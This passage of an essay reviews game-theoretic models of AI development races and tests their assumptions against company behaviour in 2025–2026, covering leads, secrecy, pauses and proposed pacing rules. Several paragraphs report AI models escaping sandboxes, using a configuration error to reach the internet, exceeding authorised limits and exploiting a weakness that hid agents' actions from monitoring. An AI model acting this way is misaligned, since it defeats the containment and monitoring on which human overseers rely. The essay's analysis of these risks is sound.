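They illustrated the theory with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode fits the idea that a state takes risks when it thinks it is behind and can't see its rival's real strength. But it is one of a few cases chosen to illustrate the model. The danger also came largely from having more missiles, whereas the model is about careless development.

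### Racers with different motives

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity. If two teams have different enmities, information is public and luck plays no part, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the second team's enmity. The leader's own enmity does not affect this level, because the second team decides whether to overtake based on how much it would itself mind losing.

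In the earlier race, team A led team B by 0.2, both had an enmity of 0.5, and the chance of disaster was 60 percent. If B's enmity falls to 0.25, A can double its safety level to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. If only A's enmity falls, the chance of disaster stays at 60 percent. Efforts to build trust would therefore do the most good with the team that is behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. A state that is less concerned about disaster takes fewer precautions, and a more cautious rival then cuts its own to keep up. They expected autocracies to be less cautious because democracies generally take more care to limit casualties in war, but this is weak evidence about how either would handle AI.

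They also considered races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Suppose two states have no information, μ and enmity are both 1, and there is no luck. If only the winner's precautions matter, both states choose a safety level of 0.5. If the loser's precautions matter equally, both choose 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. Precautions still slow each state down, but they now protect its prize only half as much.

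### A race with many rounds

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied a race with many rounds, in which developers earn something each round and the first to finish wins a large prize. Unsafe developers work v times as fast as safe ones but have a chance p of a disaster in which they lose everything. Developers tend to copy strategies that have earned others high payoffs, rather than calculating an equilibrium.

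When the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, two thresholds matter:

- Developers are better off if they are all safe when p > 1 − 1/v. Unsafe developers share the prize v times as soon, but keep it only with probability 1 − p.
- Safe behaviour spreads when p > 1 − 1/(3v). A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets half against its own kind and all of it against a safe one, which is three times as much in total.

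If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, regulation helps because everyone would gain from safety, but copying one another leads developers to be unsafe. Above 78 percent, developers become safe without regulation. Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues think regulation could do harm by delaying the benefits.

That last conclusion depends on whose benefits count. Han and colleagues measured welfare by the developers' average payoff and found similar results when a disaster hits all the racers. But a bystander who gets no share of the prize would be unlikely to accept a 30 percent chance of disaster to get AI sooner.

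Repeated rounds let a developer punish a rival for cutting corners, which helps most when the race is no longer close to winner-take-all. Han and colleagues included developers who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. These developers did not change the thresholds in a short race with a huge prize, but they did well in very long races, where most of the money comes from the individual rounds. With a prize of 10,000 and earnings of 4 a round, the prize is worth 100 a round in a 100-round race but only 0.01 a round in a million-round race.

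*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which two states can wait until they understand a technology better. The states gain knowledge at random times. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or fail, in which case the race goes on. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can win without risk.

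In this model, making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. The table shows one of the paper's examples, in which enmity is 0.3 and one state starts a step ahead. Where there are several equilibria, the table uses the safest one.

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, and use a weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
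| 18% | The leader uses a weaker version and the laggard waits, but both use the most powerful one if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both use the most powerful version they have | 17% |

Reducing the risk of each use from 25 to 16 percent more than quadruples the chance that the race ends in disaster, because the states stop waiting. But if the risk falls below about 9 percent, the race is safer than it was at 18 percent.

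The model also changes the 2013 result that, with public information, a bigger lead is always at least as safe as a smaller one. If enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology has a decent chance of winning, the laggard gambles on it. Once the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so a close race can be less dangerous than one with a gap. A laggard with almost no chance of winning gives up, which is safer still. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tested people, also linked falling behind to unsafe choices.

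### Firms that watch each other and can slow down

A racer in the 2013 model can't respond when its rival slows down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. Both firms earn profits throughout, so coming second is worth something.

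Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year if both firms race, and safety research advances at half their top speed. If they slow to the pace of safety research, profits grow by 10 percent a year and there is no risk. Both firms do better by slowing down if racing carries a constant risk of more than 10 percent a year.

The firms may still race, depending on the level of risk. Of racing and lasting restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when risk is low, and only restraint is when risk is high. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

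Secrecy is harmful here because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and so has more to gain by breaking away. The 2013 model could not include this effect, because its teams chose their precautions only once and had no restraint to enforce.

But more transparency can also do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. If firms trust each other's rationality and see immediately when one stops, they stop before the risk from further progress outweighs the gain in profits. With too little trust, they race until a disaster happens, and one eventually will. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.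 Stopping first becomes attractive again only if detection gets faster still.

### When delay helps and discoveries spread

In the 2013 model, precautions slow a team down, but delay alone does not make AI safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), models safety knowledge as accumulating over time, so a slower company has more of it when it reaches each level of capability. Three companies choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. Each gains from coming first but bears only part of the extra danger its speed creates.

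In Gan's main example, three companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that set the best pace for the three companies together would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4 percent. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, would cut it only to 54 percent. If one company slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

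These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and the direction of the result is more believable than its size. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would use half their computing power for capability research. The slow path is also extreme, since by Gan's formula a 69-month path means using only about 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research while the total supply keeps doubling every six months.

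Gan also dropped the assumption that companies develop their abilities independently. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger from its own research, so all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Bostrom's warning that openness could tighten a race concerns ordinary, partial openness, so it doesn't contradict this result. As Gan acknowledges, real companies publish late and keep some work private. Such partial openness can help a rival catch up without removing the reward for getting ahead.

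In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the nuclear inspection agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a pact between two states in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

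### Is racing self-defeating?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions usually behind calls for the United States to race also make a race extremely dangerous. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If they hold, the paper argues, a race would increase the risks of a war between great powers, loss of control over AI, and damage to liberal democracy.

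A war between great powers could begin with the kind of first strike that Brundage worried about. Rendall and colleagues, citing Katzke and Futerman, add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

Katzke and Futerman concluded that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a state prefers to hold back if it can trust its rival to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would want to race even then.

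Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how dangerous it is. Suppose a state values a safe victory at 1, defeat or catastrophe at 0, and an agreement not to race at 0.7. If racing while its rival holds back carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8, and the state is tempted to break the agreement. At 40 percent, racing is worth 0.6, and the state prefers to keep the agreement. In both cases, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Katzke and Futerman think that cooperation is achievable, but a government that puts the danger at 20 percent would not see the race as a trust dilemma.

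*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, though it is not a reply to them. In its model, a disaster does the same harm to every player no matter who deploys the AI, so the harm cancels out when a player decides whether to wait. A state that expects its rival to go ahead faces the disaster anyway, and can only affect who wins. This reasoning works if the rival will go ahead regardless, and just as dangerously. If one state's restraint makes the other slow down, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's models, the harm from a disaster again affects the decision to wait.

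*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is closer to Katzke and Futerman. Two states choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The winner's advantage can range from none to total, and it is uncertain whether superintelligence is possible. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. States in its model cannot choose to keep racing with somewhat better precautions, which is the choice at the centre of the 2013 model.

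### Can talk of a race cause one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) observed that people increasingly described AI development as a race for strategic advantage. They considered the dangers of both this rhetoric and an actual race, including pressure to cut corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2026 chapter, "The most dangerous fiction".

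In the race models, a state chooses its precautions according to what it believes about its rivals and the prize. Those beliefs can be wrong, and talk alone could change them. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could increase the danger, because states take fewer precautions when they think small leads will decide the race. They also quoted Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that the Germans would not succeed. Americans feared a German bomb, although Germany never got close to building one.

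The criticism applies to some of the early papers more than others. Shulman and Armstrong put "arms races" in their title and suggested that a lead of a few months might let one country disarm the rest. An official who believed this, but thought accidents unlikely, could easily take it as a reason to race. *Racing to the Precipice* is harder to read that way, since it mostly shows how racing can make teams lose the prize.

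All of these writers wanted less racing, and anyone designing an agreement to prevent a race would have had to describe one. The early papers may have influenced how people now talk about AI, but there is little evidence that they started the race.

### Which of the 2013 results survive

The best-supported result is that competitors can end up taking more risk than they would choose together. It appears in single-round and multi-round models, in models with and without luck, and in models where whoever comes second also profits. It does not always hold, because very high risk can make racers careful even without an agreement. Higher enmity also remains dangerous, and in Stafford and colleagues' model it is the only main factor that never reduces the risk.

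The 2013 warning about adding teams holds up fairly well too. In Gan's model, adding companies makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each company adds its own danger, each may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. They also found that in a large enough market, firms race even when they expect success to leave them worse off.

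None of these models can measure the real danger, and most are built partly from earlier ones, so their agreement is only moderate evidence. But it does show that these results don't depend on how Armstrong and colleagues scored the race.

The result about public information is much weaker. It holds only in races where small leads matter a great deal, and even then it leaves out the value of being able to check that a rival has slowed down. The conclusion that a big lead is safe is similarly fragile, because it assumes that a team that sees it is behind will not gamble on the technology it already has.

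## Lead size, information and total victory: the assumptions against the record

Whether the race models describe real companies depends on how far ahead a leader has to be, what rivals know about each other and how much the winner gets. The early writers made different assumptions about all of these:

| Case | Lead the winner needs | What rivals know of each other | Does the winner take everything? |
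|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Sandberg, late breakthrough | No figure; the first project with the software can run many copies at once | Little, since the breakthrough is a surprise | It gets a strong advantage |
| Shulman and Armstrong | A few months or years | Something, through spying, but a state may hide an intelligence explosion | Possibly, if it disarms its rivals in time |
| Yudkowsky, local takeoff | As little as seven days | Little, since leading projects keep most research secret | Yes, it can shut down or restrict its rivals |
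| Yudkowsky, distributed takeoff | No small lead is enough | A lot, since projects sell or publish most advances | No |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any margin in capability minus safety | Nothing, their own capability only, or everything | Only the first AI counts, but a loser values a rival's safe success at 1 − e |

These writers disagreed about lead size partly because they were asking different questions. Armstrong and colleagues wanted to know who would finish first, so a lead of an hour counted as much as a lead of a year. For Shulman and Armstrong, the lead had to be long enough for a state to develop new weapons and disarm its rivals. Seven days was enough for Yudkowsky because he expected the AI's abilities to rise sharply near the end.

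Most of the evidence on these assumptions comes from companies. The 2011 abstract dealt with states, but a reader who commented on it asked whether a corporate arms race should be considered too, and mentioned IBM's work on simulating a brain.

### How far ahead is the leader?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on more than 50 tests, gives a rough idea of leads among publicly released models. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the top spot and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

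These figures count models instead of companies, so they understate how long a company led. OpenAI's o1-mini reached the top on 12 September 2024 and stayed there for 96 days, until OpenAI's own o1 replaced it. The two models kept OpenAI in the lead for at least 194 days in a row. In 2025 it led for at least another 119 days, with o3-pro and then GPT-5.

Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically significant. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and the earlier GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7, but the uncertainty in each score is several times larger than the difference. Counting only clear improvements would have made several of the leads moderately longer.

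A month's lead also represents more progress than it used to. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. GPT-4's 352-day lead represented nearly 8 points at the earlier pace. At the later pace, a lead of a little over six months represents the same gain.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points from January to May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag was six months. That fits the 8-point gap better, since the best models gain about 7.5 points in six months.

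The gap between countries is similar in size. Epoch AI reports that American developers have made every leading model since 2023, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14. Shulman and Armstrong had in mind a lead of about this size, a few months, but theirs began when one state had AI that could start an intelligence explosion. These gaps are between products that people can already buy or download.

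The gap between two companies' release dates can also differ from the gap between the dates they finished their models. Suppose a company releases a model 49 days before its rival releases an equally good one. If the company tested its model for 90 days before release and the rival tested for 30, the company finished 109 days ahead. If the company tested for 30 days and the rival for 90, the rival finished 11 days earlier. Release dates therefore understate the lead of a company that tests for longer than its rivals and overstate the lead of one that tests for less time.

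Some private leads don't appear in the index. Epoch AI scores only models with enough public test results, and notes that the leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, its data list an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without a score. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Their true lag is therefore probably longer than four months.

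Developers can make their models look better by publishing only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. But even accurate scores don't measure how quickly a company could use a model to build the next one, which is the kind of lead that mattered most to Yudkowsky.

### What companies show and what they hide

AI companies know more about each other than teams with private information in the 2013 model, but much less than teams with public information. They publish test scores and system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. They usually keep secret their training methods and most of what their unreleased models can do. Armstrong and colleagues mentioned uncertain, "fuzzy" knowledge of capability as a possible refinement of their model, but didn't work out how it would affect the risk.

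Published scores may become a worse guide to the models companies have, because a rival that looks only at released models will underestimate a company that withholds its best ones. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, says that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. Anthropic has also pushed back its release schedule.

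Companies still reveal some things about their unreleased models. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts said the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. With the announcement, Anthropic warned people who rely on the standards and also gave rivals an idea of what its private models could do.

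A company may not know exactly how safe its own work is either, an uncertainty the 2013 model leaves out. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported in October that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

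Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies compare their progress using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. They would agree not to pass a certain score until they can monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI published figures for its own models for the first time.

Pachocki acknowledges that this measure doesn't directly track the tasks people care about, and better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score. Companies also calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. They would probably need outside auditors before they trusted each other's numbers. The 2013 warning about public information hardly applies here, because companies would share the figures to check that everyone was keeping to a common limit.

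### Do companies trade safety for speed?

In the 2013 model, when information is public and luck plays no part, the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead. Suppose, for example, that full precautions take six months and enmity is 0.5. A leader three months ahead can take all of them, while one seven weeks ahead chooses a safety level of about 0.54, which leaves a 46 percent chance of disaster.

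Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 follows similar reasoning. The company had promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is the clearest example of a company tying its caution to its lead. A pause is only one of the precautions available to Anthropic, so it could still take others when a rival is close behind.

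In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down and did not ask for an immediate pause. The race models cannot represent a letter like this because they treat each company as a single decision-maker whose staff all want the same thing.

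OpenAI's pauses fit the race model less well. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running AI systems. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

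OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions before resuming training. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

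A racing company can still have selfish reasons to pause. OpenAI had just learned that its safeguards were weaker than it thought, and an AI that breaks into other people's computers is bad for the company that built it. Stopping for 11 days also puts a company only slightly behind, because the best models gain 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or less than half a point in 11 days. The pauses show that OpenAI will stop after a serious incident, but they are weak evidence that it would give up its place in the race.

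Anthropic's delay later in the year is a better test because no incident forced it. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards and a model better aligned with human values, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

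The six-week delay is a real setback because it is nearly as long as the median model stays in the lead. The setback is smaller than it looks because Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to make up for some of the lost time. The delay also fits the February policy if Anthropic believed it was far enough ahead to wait. If it thought its rivals were close behind, the delay is evidence against the race model.

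Some of the work Anthropic did during the delay involved no trade-off between safety and its lead. It began training sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes them harder to steal, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. In the 2013 model, every precaution lowers a team's score, but security against theft also stops rivals from catching up by copying. Other changes did involve a trade-off. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were moving.

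### The calls for a slower pace

Amodei first called for a slower pace on 12 September, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. At the end of September, the companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei argued that only a law could make sure every company complied. By early December, the United States had passed no such law.

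Calls for common safety rules are consistent with the race model, in which every team would gain from a rule that also bound its rivals. A company can sincerely want such a rule and still race until it gets one. UA.News reports that OpenAI researchers want common safety rules for the industry because, without them, careful companies would lose to rivals that ignore the risks.

Amodei's proposals include a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. For the first 14 days after training, the company couldn't use the new model for any research meant to increase AI capabilities, but could use it for safety work. He compared the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the longer Chinese version of the article.

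The comparison suits Yudkowsky's account of Fermi's pile, in which the speed of growth depended on the length of each cycle. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, a company could use new models to build better ones only about four to six times a year, even if training took no time. The rule would stop the leader from completing several rounds of improvement before the rival finished its first model, but it would not remove a seven-week lead, because the rival would have to wait too.

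Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different rule on the same day. It would limit how far an AI could exceed human intelligence and require companies to prove that their safeguards worked before moving to the next level. They did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

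David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because big companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups can't. Amodei replied in effect that the rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he did not say where the line should be. A rule that holds back smaller competitors could also affect the race by making the leaders' position more secure without making them more careful.

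Companies may also be unable to slow down together without the government's help. If competitors agree to delay their products, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Armstrong and colleagues did not mention this obstacle when they suggested agreements to take more precautions.

### Has anyone won?

No developer has yet had the kind of lead that the early writers described, so the record can't show whether such a lead would bring total victory. The closest case in length is GPT-4, which gave OpenAI the best product for 352 days. OpenAI did not use that time to stop its competitors, and they caught up. But GPT-4 could not do the work of AI researchers, so this case is little evidence of what would happen if a company's AI could rapidly improve itself.

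The shorter leads since then are some evidence that advantages in AI have not been compounding. If each leading model had made its owner much better at building the next one, the same company should have pulled further ahead. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong argued that if the top model's edge over the others had shrunk from 26 to 6 percent, AI was no longer a winner-take-all business. That is a reasonable view of the market for AI models, but it doesn't settle what would happen in an intelligence explosion.

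Cunningham and colleagues thought AI research was probably not yet self-sustaining. If so, both Yudkowsky and Hanson would expect leads to be small today. Hanson's view would gain much more support if AI systems took over most AI research and the leading companies still stayed within a few months of each other.

The encryption discovery is a small example of how a private lead could become power. If the attack had been practical and Anthropic had kept it secret instead of disclosing it, the company might have been able to read messages that governments and banks thought were safe. Even a practical attack would not disarm a nuclear power, and a company that used such an attack would risk its own government seizing its computers.

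Coming second might also be worth something. In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagined a distributed takeoff in which only one in a million cooperating AIs was friendly to people. He concluded that a millionth of the universe would go to purposes that people value, which he thought was "quite a lot of matter and energy". In a local takeoff, the outcome depends entirely on the goals of the one AI that wins.

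Yudkowsky also thought the two kinds of takeoff might be close enough for policy to decide which one happened. Someone who wanted a single friendly winner could give a well-intentioned project enough money, computers and talented researchers to put it far ahead of its nearest rival. Amodei's waiting period would do nearly the opposite, making it harder for any company, however well-intentioned, to turn a short lead into a decisive one.
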